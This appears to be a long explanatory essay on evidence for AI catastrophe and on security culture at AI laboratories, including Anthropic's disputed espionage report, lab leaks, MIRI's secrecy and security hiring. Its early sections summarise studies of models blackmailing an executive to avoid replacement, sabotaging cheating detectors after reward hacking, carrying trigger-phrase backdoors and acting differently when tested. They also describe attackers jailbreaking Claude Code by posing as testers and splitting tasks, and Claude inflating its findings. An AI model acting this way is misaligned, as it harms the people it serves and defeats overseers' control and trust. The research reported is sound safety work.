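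The prediction of AI catastrophe has several steps, and most of them can be tested separately. Researchers can test whether training produces aims that the developers did not intend, whether a model hides those aims, and whether it behaves differently when it thinks nobody is checking. They cannot safely test whether such a model would defeat every attempt to stop it. It is therefore reasonable to demand evidence for the earlier steps, but demanding it for the last step would make the claim impossible to establish in time to prevent the catastrophe.

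lc ranked possible demonstrations by their value. The best would show a real consumer product working against its maker's wishes. The next best would produce a failure with standard machine-learning tools, followed by experiments that add strange tools or training conditions to imitate abilities that future models may have.

Researchers had already published cases of "goal misgeneralization", in which a model learns a different goal from the one its trainers intended. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah considered most of them real but weak proofs of concept. The models behaved much the same after training as during it, did no scheming, and would have improved with more varied training data. The greater fear was of a model that would behave well in every test and turn on people later. Shah wanted experiments that came closer to this, preferably ones not designed to produce the failure.

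In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave misaligned answers, such as that AIs should enslave humans, about 20 per cent of the time. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The researchers also trained a version that misbehaved only when a trigger phrase was present, so an ordinary test would have missed it. They designed that trigger, but they did not design the spread of misalignment from code to other subjects.

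In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. This behaviour involves planning towards a goal, which Shah's weak examples lacked, but the researchers had written a story that left the model few other ways to avoid replacement. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often models would do this in a real office. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent where it stated that it was a test, which suggests that tests a model recognises may understate the problem.

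MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) relied less on an invented story in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but also began to misbehave in other ways. When asked to help write a program to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting largely prevented the wider misbehaviour. A verbal argument alone would probably not have produced that remedy.

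The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was closer to lc's first category, though the main model was not a consumer product and nobody intended the attack as a demonstration. Alignment still has nothing like tens of thousands of exploits. Since 2025 its researchers have had results as well as arguments to support the early steps, but those results do not establish the last one.

### Security professionals ask Anthropic for proof

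Security professionals applied their own standard to a security claim that Anthropic made in November 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation that the company had detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations and broken into a handful of them. To get Claude to cooperate, the attackers posed as employees of a security firm doing defensive tests and divided the work into tasks that each looked harmless on their own.

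Anthropic claimed that Claude had carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work by itself. It based this figure on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the pattern of activity, but did not say whether it was counting hours, commands or decisions. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a vulnerability, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the attack. The human's share of the time was therefore between about 1 and 14 per cent. But ordinary hacking software also runs for hours once started, so time and speed alone do not show how much Claude decided.

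Anthropic first wrote in its public summary that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. The next day Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". The correction is large, and speed was one of the company's main reasons for thinking the AI had worked independently.

Many security professionals were unimpressed by Anthropic's paper, particularly because it lacked indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as an attacker's network address or the fingerprint of a malicious file, that other organisations can look for in their own records. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a hacker called djnn, who said such a report normally includes domain names, file fingerprints, the addresses and dates of phishing emails, the tools the attackers used, and a mapping of their methods to a standard catalogue. Djnn found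 none of these and thought the paper "smells like bullshit". Anthropic had mentioned network scanners and password crackers without naming specific ones.

The Stack contrasted this with an October 2025 report by the security firm Volexity, which also believed that a China-linked group was using language models. Volexity published indicators and explained that it had based its judgement on several clues taken together, including the attackers' nonsensical decisions.

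The British researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote on LinkedIn that Anthropic's report contained nothing defenders could act on, and that existing products could already detect the techniques it described. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures. According to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, she wrote that outsiders could not yet tell which tasks AI had really accelerated or how often humans had to step in. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs.

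Indicators would help a company find out whether the same group had attacked it, and could confirm that the break-ins happened, but they would show little about how much of the work Claude had done. To assess that, outsiders would need the prompts and logs that Easterly and Tentler asked for, which only Anthropic and the attackers had.

Some critics accepted the story but faulted the report. The security blog mbgsec (2025) called the attack "a big deal", though it described the attackers as capable rather than sophisticated. It complained that Anthropic had published no indicators, code or network recordings, yet had given any capable hacker a blueprint for repeating the attack. If so, the report was more useful to attackers than to defenders. Publishing the prompts might have helped attackers further, which is a real difficulty with demanding public proof. Publishing the network addresses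 of servers the attackers had already used would have carried little of that risk.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. The company did not want to make them public. Klein said the attribution to China was based on the group's infrastructure, behaviour and choice of targets, and that the group kept office hours and was idle on weekends and during a Chinese holiday. He said there was more evidence that he could not disclose.

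Klein described more human involvement than the company's summary, which spoke of an attack "executed without substantial human intervention". He said that people had built the framework that directed Claude, which was the hardest part, and that a human had to review Claude's results before it went on to the next stage. He estimated that without Claude the operation would have taken a team of about ten. The company acknowledged in its report that Claude had exaggerated its findings and invented some credentials, so the attackers had to check its claims.

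The private sharing allowed some outsiders to check part of the story, but everyone else had only the word of a company that sells the product in question. SC Media noted that when a claim is extraordinary, the security community usually looks for technical indicators and confirmation from victims and governments, which often takes time.

Officials responded sooner, and within two weeks the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) cited the report in a letter asking Anthropic to testify. Axios reported that Logan Graham of Anthropic later told lawmakers that companies need "good and quick and sensitive channels" for sharing information about AI threats. The campaign also has an entry in ATT&CK, the non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods, which critics had expected Anthropic to use. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques, which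 makes the claims easier to use, but it cites only Anthropic's own report as evidence for each one and so adds no new support.

Anthropic's later publications come closer to what the critics wanted. The company mapped the methods of 832 banned accounts, selected because it had enough detail about them, to the ATT&CK catalogue. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes indicators of compromise for several groups and names many of their tools. It calls the 2025 campaign "suspected state-sponsored", which is more cautious than the original wording.

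In one of the new cases, a Russian espionage group took over hotel Wi-Fi systems to reach guests connected with Ukraine. Anthropic names the malware, and Microsoft had already described the same method of theft and delivery in July 2026. Outsiders can therefore compare the two companies' accounts, but the evidence of how much Claude was involved still comes from Anthropic's records.

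## What safety advocates expected of laboratories

Information security and AI alignment are different jobs, and a security team can do good work catching a Russian espionage group even if no one at the company knows how to align an AI. But because both are called security, some safety advocates have reasoned, roughly, that a laboratory that takes one seriously will be good at the other. Yudkowsky, who brought Schneier's phrase "security mindset" to alignment, has mostly not reasoned this way.

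### Two items on Yudkowsky's list

In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (November 2017), Yudkowsky answered a researcher who had asked what a good AGI project would need. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do.) He listed trustworthy leaders, the ability to keep research secret, operational security ("opsec"), a commitment to the common good, an "alignment mindset", and enough resources to stay ahead of less careful competitors.

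Operational security, or opsec, means protecting a laboratory's code from theft. At the lowest grade, strangers cannot wander through the building. At the grade Eliezer Yudkowsky considered adequate, even a major government could not quietly steal the code without unusual effort. Staff would pass checks like those for a government security clearance, and the code would run on machines in a guarded room, cut off from the internet.

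Alignment mindset is graded separately. At the lowest grade, some of a project's leaders vaguely understand that an AI does not automatically do what the boss wants. Ordinary paranoia about AI raises a project only to the next grade. An adequate project has a technical lead who can invent deep new safety measures and has the authority to insist on them. It also keeps a written list of its assumptions and checks whether they are still true.

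A project could therefore have excellent operational security and no idea how to align its AI. MIRI's strategy summary from the same year also lists strong operational security and security mindset as separate requirements. MIRI's Rob Bensinger quoted the summary in the comments on the 2022 LessWrong copy of *Six Dimensions*.

Yudkowsky did connect operational security (opsec) with alignment. He expected a period of at least a year in which a thief could strip the safeguards from the code and destroy the world, while the project was still working out how to use its own AI safely. If so, alignment would do no good without opsec, though different people could provide each. He also wanted to look for alignment researchers among brilliant young computer security researchers, because he thought they might have the right kind of mind. He wrote of this idea, "Maybe that'll fail just as badly, but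 I want to see it tried."

A reader of *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* called better internet security a good prerequisite for any sort of AI security, and thought that building critical systems simple enough to prove secure was more plausible than making sure nobody ever builds an unfriendly AI. Someone replied that an AGI has no separate "friendly part", just as an operating system has no separate "secure part". Provably secure systems might well protect a power station from a hostile AI, which would be useful, but they would not make the AI less hostile.

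### A founder, not an adviser

Coral's advice in that dialogue is about who should be in charge. Mr Topaz, the head of Amber's drone company, has raised $100 million and plans to think about security after the prototype works. When Amber worries that somebody will trick the drones into giving away money, Topaz answers that of course nobody will program them to do that. Amber wants to find him an adviser.

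Coral thinks relying on a security adviser is hopeless. For something as hard as a new secure operating system, she would want three experienced security professionals working full time with high authority, one of them a cofounder. An adviser has to win an argument every time she wants something inconvenient, and people soon tire of listening to her. Mr Topaz would also have trouble choosing a good adviser. Coral borrows this point from the startup investor Paul Graham, who observed that executives without good taste in design cannot tell which designers have it.

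Coral also expects a secure version of a new kind of system to take at least 50 per cent or two years longer to build, whichever is less, than a careless project with the same people and tools. A two-year project would then take at least three years, and a ten-year project at least twelve. She calls even this very optimistic. She reasons that anyone who finds a fast way to work carefully can work faster still by leaving out the care. This is a good argument that security takes extra time, but it doesn't support her specific figures, and she gives no data for them.

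In *Six Dimensions*, Yudkowsky applies Graham's point to AI projects and concludes that a new one will by default have an inadequate alignment mindset. In 2017 he thought a project could avoid this essentially only by trusting him or Nate Soares, although he did not rule out one led by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. He also considered a two-year lead over competitors adequate. That lead would just cover Coral's delay, and the figure may come from there, though he does not say so.

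As evidence that the skill is rare, Coral cites the many websites that require a capital letter and a digit, which leads customers to choose "Password1!". She infers that nobody with both the knowledge and the standing told the chief executive that this was silly. One commenter offered a simpler explanation, that password strength is hard to measure, most ready-made tools are poor, and many of these companies have little to lose. Their password rules therefore show how careful companies are when little is at stake, which is a poor guide to how careful a company will be when its drones carry cash.

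The same commenter, citing the book *Founders at Work*, offered PayPal as a counterexample. In the commenter's account, PayPal did not expect to deal with fraud when it started, yet became successful largely because it learned to fight it. This is good evidence against the claim that a company must plan its security from the beginning, but weaker evidence against the claim about founders, because Max Levchin, whom the commenter credits, was a PayPal founder and had the authority that Coral says an adviser lacks.

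PayPal could also learn from each fraud, because it lost only some money and could apply what it learned to the next one. A laboratory can learn from jailbreaks in the same way, but not from a failure that leaves nobody able to apply the lesson.

Another commenter described a large, long-established maker of medical equipment that became reasonably good at security only late. The company put one of its own development managers in charge, let him hire consultants, and sent him to courses and hackers' conferences. After some years he could judge the consultants' work and recognise the right people to hire. If this is accurate, an organisation can avoid Graham's problem by training someone it already trusts to be a competent judge. The commenter had seen a second company try the same thing, but its security staff grew tired of having no influence and left. Both stories fit Coral's view that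 authority matters, but the first counts against her view that the skill has to be there at the start.

Several readers suggested using money to persuade Mr Topaz. One proposed building an isolated copy of the drone system and paying anyone who could break it. His investors would readily accept this, and it would get people to search seriously for flaws in the design. Another asked why Coral did not propose paying $10 million for each security hole. Somebody replied that such schemes, called bug bounties, often fail because companies refuse to pay for flaws that the person in charge considers unimportant. Mr Topaz might refuse for this reason, since he thinks buffer overflows are silly.

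A bounty would still be worth trying for drones, since a hacked test drone hurts nobody and may convince someone who ignores arguments. It would help an AI laboratory less, because bounty hunters can find prompts that make today's model misbehave but can't search for flaws the way a much more capable model would. Paying for reports of flaws also doesn't make anyone redesign the system. The developers at elspood's client got a free report of their website's flaw every year and kept adding filters instead of redesigning the site.

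### Multiplying small odds

Amber still argues that it would be valuable to raise Mr Topaz's chance of building secure drones, even if only from zero to 10 per cent. Coral answers that this kind of help multiplies a project's odds instead of adding percentage points to its chance of success.

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose the odds against Mr Topaz are 1,000,000 to 1 and tactful advice makes his odds of success five times better. The odds against him are then 200,000 to 1, and he will still almost certainly fail. The same improvement would raise another project's chance of success from 15 per cent to about 47 per cent. Its odds would rise from 0.15/0.85, or about 0.176, to about 0.88, which corresponds to a chance of 0.88/1.88.

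| Chance before | Chance after a fivefold improvement in odds | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.0004 |
| 15% | 47% | 32 |
| 50% | 83% | 33 |
| 95% | 99% | 4 |

These chances rise with the number of improvements along an S-shaped "logistic" curve, which is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Mr Topaz would need nearly nine fivefold improvements to reach an even chance, and the first few would seem to achieve nothing. Coral therefore advises helping projects already on the steep part of the curve and giving up on the rest.

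In *Six Dimensions*, Yudkowsky judged that neither OpenAI nor DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was "out of the basement" on alignment mindset. He guessed that DeepMind might begin to rise from the bottom if it also kept its research secret, improved its operational security and put trustworthy people in charge.

Coral's arithmetic is correct, but her pessimism comes from her one-in-a-million estimate, and she knows Mr Topaz only from Amber's description. The commenter who brought up PayPal asked whether she could make a million such predictions and be wrong only once, and pointed out that a person with the security mindset should doubt her own model too. Suppose Coral is 99 per cent sure of her figure but allows a 1 per cent chance that the project is really one of those with a 15 per cent chance of success. Her advice then raises the average chance of success from about 0.15 to 0.47 per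 cent. That is still low, but the gain is about 800 times as large as the one she calculated.

Some kinds of help do not multiply the odds. If there were a one-in-ten chance that the investors would replace Mr Topaz with somebody whose project had a 15 per cent chance, the drones' prospects would rise to 1.5 per cent. Coral would doubt that the investors could recognise such a person, but the curve does not support that claim about investors.

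The expectation that a project either succeeds or fails completely also has little basis in security practice. Security teams recognise many grades of success, as RAND's five levels illustrate, and TJX survived a very large failure. Coral divides success from failure more sharply because a single theft could ruin the drone company, and Yudkowsky does so because he expects a single failure to kill everyone. Readers who think a laboratory could contain and repair some alignment failures have less reason to dismiss one that is only halfway competent.

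### Whether worried laboratories guard their secrets

*Six Dimensions* grades a laboratory's concern about misaligned AI separately from its protection of model weights, and does not predict that a laboratory with the first will do well at the second. The closest statement to such a prediction came from two advocates, one of them on Anthropic's security staff, who urged alignment researchers to take up information security. They thought closer contact between the fields could improve the security culture of AI organisations as well as alignment research, which is more a hope than a prediction. The idea that worry about misalignment would by itself make a laboratory careful is therefore an inference from the borrowed phrase "security mindset", and readers should not attribute it to Yudkowsky.

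Amber says that Mr Topaz is capable of worrying, because he fears that a competitor will build the drones first and misuse them. Coral answers that this kind of fear is far more common than the fear that one's own product will behave strangely. By this reasoning, a chief executive might hire excellent guards because he fears China or a competitor, but never wonder what his own model will do.

The best recent evidence that laboratories worried about AI risk are also careful about security comes from Anthropic's October 2026 filing for an initial public offering. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), the company delayed the pre-training of a new model, the first and largest stage of its training, for more than a month to strengthen its defences against the theft of weights and intellectual property. Anthropic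 also warned investors in the filing that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

The delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November sounds similar but is weaker evidence. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company held back the public release and limited its own employees' use of the model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was concerned that people would misuse the model or that it would take unauthorised actions such as hacking. He did not give theft of the weights as a reason. Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a delay of at least six weeks in the model's training, not its release. On either account, Anthropic delayed its work because of what the model might do, so the delay is more relevant to alignment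 and misuse than to guarding secrets.

In March, the same company left details of an unreleased model and a private event for chief executives in an unsecured data store, as Nolan (2026) first reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*. Nearly 3,000 files were open to the public, including a draft blog post saying that the model, Mythos, posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks.

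Days later Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, though not its model weights. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that the leak contained about 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. The company had apparently uploaded the original code along with the finished program to a public site for sharing software, and it had made a similar mistake in February 2025. It attributed the new leak to human error in packaging and said it was "not a security breach". Roy Paz, a researcher at the security firm LayerX, said that large companies usually have several checks to prevent a single mistake from exposing code.

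The group that reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access in April reportedly did so on the day Anthropic announced the model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that the group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's habits that other hackers had taken from the training-data company Mercor. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, but David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people still had access and said a leak "was bound to happen". His conclusion that China must already have access is a guess.

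In late October a startup called Cathedral Systems said it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached channels on Slack, a workplace chat service, where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic account records. The blogger thezvi, apparently discussing the same incident in *AI #192*, wrote that the intruders used flaws in other companies' software and that OpenAI also relies on Slack.

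OpenAI's record is no better. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that staff had raised concerns with leaders and the board since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. Most of the company's code was in one repository, so anyone with access could read about projects unrelated to their own work, contrary to the principle of least privilege. In 2023 the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members after an outsider took details of GPT-4.

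In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the shared repository from there. In October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. OpenAI says that its weights are not in the shared repository, that it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls, and that it invests heavily in security. In August, it reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to improve its security infrastructure.

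The employees who complained were in much the same position as Coral's adviser. Some of them concluded that their leaders cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April, wrote that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security". He presumably meant that competition prevents this, but OpenAI has since moved engineers, which suggests that a serious enough scare can change it.

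These incidents count against the broad idea that people who worry about AI will be careful with everything. A company that described Mythos as dangerous left that description publicly accessible, and it was slow to learn from its first leak of Claude Code. However, none of the incidents involved the theft of weights, so they do not show that the laboratories guard weights badly.

A proper test would compare worried laboratories with unworried ones, but the public record does not allow this. The most skilled thieves are the least likely to appear in it, and a company that reports its mistakes looks worse than one that hides them. In January a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing, to benefit China, thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI.

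Nobody knows whether a laboratory could keep out a determined state, even with its best effort. One of the two advocates quoted above who hoped for a better security culture called this an untested hypothesis, and wanted people to test whether a given amount of effort can secure a given kind of system. If laboratories cannot keep states out, many alignment plans fail, because they assume that a careful laboratory can keep its work from careless ones. Anthropic's pause gives one measure of the effort, more than a month of lost training time, but little evidence of how much protection it added.

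### Keeping ideas secret

Preventing theft solves only part of the problem, because researchers give most of their ideas away. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its new research private unless it explicitly decided to release a result, which is the "default deny" rule applied to publication. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) treats many ideas close to alignment as "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless", that is, as ideas that might help someone build a more powerful AI. One reason it gives is the "conservative security mindset" that it encourages.

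MIRI used two comparisons to explain the danger of publishing safety research. Interval arithmetic tracks the largest possible rounding error in a calculation. It makes the calculation more trustworthy but never faster, so publishing a safety idea like it would do no harm. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. MIRI thought a successful theory of alignment might resemble either one, and that nobody could tell in advance which.

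MIRI also kept research private because explaining half-formed ideas takes time and helps few people. Another reason was that caution about dangerous ideas was inhibiting its researchers, who reported that they shied away from insights when they had not yet worked out whether these could help someone build a more powerful AI. They thought more freely in closed rooms where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Under the policy, researchers could discuss an idea with colleagues first and decide whether it was dangerous before MIRI published it.

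*Six Dimensions* sets a stricter standard, under which an adequate project also withholds information from those of its own staff who don't need it. Yudkowsky expected that if the key ideas leaked, others could build a dangerous AGI with a tenth of the labour. Laboratories have often been more open. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture because it attracts employees and leads to breakthroughs. MIRI kept its research from outsiders so that its staff could talk more freely among themselves. OpenAI also shared much of its work internally, and then had to worry about who had gained access to it.

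Some advocates want everyone to stop publishing. One argued that almost any idea about AI helps the people building more powerful systems more than it helps alignment researchers, because the builders are far more numerous and have more money. On this view, even research into how models work internally should stay among trusted colleagues, and publicly labeling an idea as dangerous only draws attention to it. The advocate admitted that there was no system for sharing such work privately, and suggested that researchers keep their ideas to themselves in the meantime.

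This overestimates what secrecy can do. One reply to the reader who wanted provably secure systems pointed out that a technology also spreads when other people discover it independently. If a competitor would have had the same idea six months later, hiding it gains at most six months. That might matter a great deal to a project that needs a year's lead, but it does little for a researcher who has no such project and no plan for using the time.

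The policy also conflicts with a custom that Coral describes to Amber. When someone in computer security proposes a new way to protect a system, everyone traditionally looks for reasons it might fail. Most bright ideas have flaws, and the person who had the idea is badly placed to find them. Security people keep passwords secret but generally want the method that protects them in the open. MIRI had a reason to depart from this custom, since it feared that others would use its ideas, not that they would break them. But it lost the outside criticism, and it acknowledged that the policy would make it harder to work with researchers elsewhere.

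No one outside MIRI can say whether the policy prevented any harm. According to Bensinger's comments on the LessWrong copy, Yudkowsky and Soares felt by 2022 that their past alignment research had failed. Secrecy was not necessarily to blame, because the research might have failed in public too. But MIRI had become less sure of the best path and had begun to favour more candid discussion and to release documents such as *Six Dimensions*, which it had held back for more than four years. Bensinger now wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of approaches so that much of the field could move to whichever worked best, which would require them to share their findings.

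## Friction between security professionals and effective-altruist recruiters

An organisation that wants to keep its research secret needs someone who knows how to do it. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, have encouraged one another to learn information security and have tried to recruit people who already work in it. *AI security*, a career profile from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on doing good through their work, reports that most leaders in AI safety know a lot about AI but have little hands-on experience of security.

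Security professionals and effective-altruist recruiters do not always work well together. Most of the evidence is anecdotes that effective altruists posted on their own forums, and nobody seems to have surveyed security professionals about it. The anecdotes show what people disagree about, but not how often.

### Whose losses count

The same non-profit had earlier advised that a security specialist who understood an organisation's cause could achieve more there than another hire, because standard security advice serves profit and regulation. One reader was surprised by this and asked why an organisation with unusual needs couldn't hire an ordinary professional and explain those needs.

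A commenter answered with two cases. In the first, a company with altruistic goals feared that a break-in would stop it from achieving its mission, so it hired contractors. They started writing security policies, which many companies need to reassure business customers. The policies told staff to follow the rules for the good of the company, and included the line "don't be the reason [company] loses a sale". The company had clearly told the contractors why it wanted security, and increasing sales was not the reason.

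Nobody has published the contractors' side, but it is easy to imagine. The commenter acknowledged that many organisations pretend to care more about their mission than about money and that few actually do, so a contractor has some reason to discount talk of a mission. The client could also have rewritten the offending sentence in a minute. Starting with policies at all is harder to defend, because the client was worried about intruders and had not asked for help with sales.

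The second case was a conversation with the chief information security officer of a large technology company. The commenter described the damage to the world if powerful technology leaked from an AI startup. One of the officer's recommendations was insurance, which would pay the startup after a theft but do nothing for the people the thieves went on to harm. The commenter objected that insurance would not stop a foreign state from using a stolen language model to brainwash its citizens. The officer first replied that nobody could sue the startup over that anyway, then agreed. The commenter thought the officer was unused to considering risks beyond a company's success and survival, rather than callous.

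The officer was reasoning like the manager who rejects a monitoring system because most of a billion-dollar loss would fall on other people. Companies usually pay security officers to reason this way, and one who spent the budget on protecting strangers would have to justify it to the chief executive. The altruistic client wants harm to strangers counted. The officer accepted this once the commenter raised it, so a frank conversation at the start may prevent some of the trouble, though it had not worked with the contractors.

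The reader drew a different conclusion from the one the career advisers wanted. If professionals have the skills but miss the point, the reader suggested, a consultancy could help organisations brief and manage them, and relatively few altruists would need to learn security. Another commenter liked the idea but wanted the consultancy to solve the problem for one or two organisations before trying to help ten. They also thought each organisation should have its own head of security, with the power to make decisions and personal responsibility for the result, both of which consultants usually lack.

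The commenter who gave the two cases thought contractors could still do technical jobs that require much expertise but little judgement about the mission, such as installing a security product. This division of work seems sensible. A contractor can configure a firewall well without caring who would suffer from a theft, but whoever decides which thefts matter most needs to know the organisation's purpose.

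### A year in consulting

One effective altruist heard that information security was a promising way to do good and took a junior job at a large consulting firm. After a year and five projects, each for a different client, he advised others against doing the same.

In his view, most of the projects had no method that could improve anyone's security. A typical consultant would ask whether the client had installed a certain program, hear that it was too expensive, and write in the report that the client's system was therefore highly insecure. On other projects, consultants graded security from 1 to 5 by impression, then did arithmetic with the grades until they had a picture they thought the client would like.

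Averaging the grades can be misleading. Suppose one client gets a 4 for its network, backups and staff training but a 1 for its passwords, while a second gets a 3 for everything. The first has the higher average, 3.25 against 3. But the other three grades don't matter to a thief who can guess the administrator's password, so the first client may well be easier to rob.

He also complained that colleagues used words such as "resilience" without agreeing on what they meant, and he estimated that only about one in ten understood risk as a matter of probability. If a consultant gives each of 100 similar clients a 5 per cent chance of a theft this year, about five should suffer one, and if 30 do, the consultant was wrong. If the consultant instead grades each client's risk as a 2 or a 3, without saying how likely a theft is, no number of thefts could show that a grade was wrong.

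Compliance language describes security as a list of requirements that a client does or does not meet. It is useful because an outsider can check a requirement, such as installing updates on time, without estimating a probability. If that requirement had covered employees' home computers, it might have removed the old flaw that helped thieves break into LastPass. But a company can meet every requirement and still be easy to break into. Probabilities are less scientific than they look when the event is rare. Known leaks of a leading model's weights are so rare that a consultant who puts the chance of one at 5 per cent is also giving an impression, although a manager can at least multiply that figure by the size of the potential loss.

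The former consultant thought his colleagues mostly wanted money and prestige, and that the firm mainly wanted to win the next contract with as little effort as possible. Some colleagues openly shared tricks for appearing to know more than they did. One was to ask a question using the client's technical terms, then sit through the awkward silence until the client explained them.

His evidence is limited because he was new, saw only one firm, and had heard from only a handful of other consultants who agreed with him. He acknowledged that security consulting might be very different elsewhere, and that he could not tell which faults came from security and which from consulting. After a year in a junior role, he would also have had little chance to find out what his clients did with the reports.

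But several people with experience in the field supported him. Someone who had received such consultants' advice wrote that it produced only paperwork, some of it useful but none worth the time. A developer who had spent about six years building security products at three companies thought almost the entire software industry helped its customers tick boxes. He had worked at one place that took security seriously, but had seen so much of the rest that he never intended to work in security again.

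### Certificates and standards

The former consultant recommended self-study instead of consulting. He told readers to build and secure a home network, learn basic cryptography, practise on hacking puzzles and subscribe to Schneier's newsletter. He advised against formal certificates and was suspicious of consultants who relied heavily on industry standards, which in his experience people treated as beyond question. He argued that the people who write the standards have no incentive to put extra effort into making them useful in practice.

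A security specialist at a large European energy company disagreed with part of this. The specialist, a longtime hacker, had spent a year in a job that included watching for intrusions and carrying out penetration tests, which are authorised attacks meant to find weaknesses. Colleagues had told the specialist stories about well-known consulting firms that matched the critic's. But the specialist said some certificates require extensive knowledge, and would trust someone with the OSCE, an advanced qualification in attacking systems, to carry out a penetration test.

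The specialist also defended standards and similar guidance. Working through the recommendations in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, for example, makes people consider many ways a system could fail, and much of this guidance records lessons from real failures. A beginner who studies alone may never think of a type of attack that she would have found in the catalogue.

Another reader asked about the better-known certificates connected with SANS, a training organisation. The former consultant replied that one of the exams had 115 questions, which he assumed were multiple choice, and a pass mark of 70 per cent. He suspected he could pass after a couple of attempts with little actual knowledge. His judgement is probably too harsh. If each question offers four answers, someone who guesses every time will get about 29 right, far short of the 81 needed to pass. To average 81, a candidate has to know about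 70 answers and guess the other 45.

Such an exam will therefore exclude people who know almost nothing about the subject, but it may reveal little about whether a person can judge how secure a system is, which was the critic's main complaint. Almost all his colleagues held such a certificate, and few had impressed him. An employer can reasonably use a certificate to decide whom to interview, but it is weak evidence for deciding whom to put in charge.

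### Knowing security or sharing the cause

80,000 Hours now recommends AI security mainly to people who already have security experience. It says they can learn what they need to know about AI much faster than an AI specialist can learn security, because most of the AI knowledge is conceptual and they can teach it to themselves. They would need little of it on the first day in most roles. The security mindset takes time and practice to acquire, and 80,000 Hours considers the problems too urgent for AI specialists to start from scratch.

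According to 80,000 Hours, some safety leaders do not notice when their ideas overlap with existing security work. A footnote in the profile gives the example of AI control, the study of how to prevent a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned. Much of the early research missed useful ideas from sandboxing, which security engineers had already developed for similar problems. A new colleague from the security industry could save safety leaders months if they listen to her.

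This fits poorly with the habit of hiring people who share the movement's values, though the habit has some justification. A small organisation with nobody else who understands security can't easily supervise its head of security, so it wants someone who will make the right trade-offs unprompted, which the contractors who wrote about lost sales did not do. A person who cares about the cause may also stay when a bank offers more money.

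Effective altruism has few suitable people to choose from. In one discussion of the earlier career advice, a commenter said that organisations needed heads of security who could explain the risks to a chief executive, choose sensible policies and recruit others who understood the subject. The reply was that such people are usually senior, that the whole industry is short of them, and that effective altruists tend to be young. 80,000 Hours also says the field has far more junior than senior people.

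Shared values are not much protection against theft. A spy who exploits an employee's existing beliefs, as in RAND's example, will have an easier job at an organisation that recruits people who share one belief.

A mentor who advises effective altruists on technology careers thinks the new enthusiasm for security can go too far. He used to reassure IT workers that they didn't need to retrain as machine-learning researchers, and then people began asking him how to retrain as security specialists. He argues that an organisation with an IT team and one security specialist is likely to be more secure than one with a security team and no other technologists, because people who understand the basic systems build them well in the first place. His view is consistent with the shortage that 80,000 Hours describes, since a newly retrained beginner doesn't fill a vacancy for somebody with 15 years' experience.

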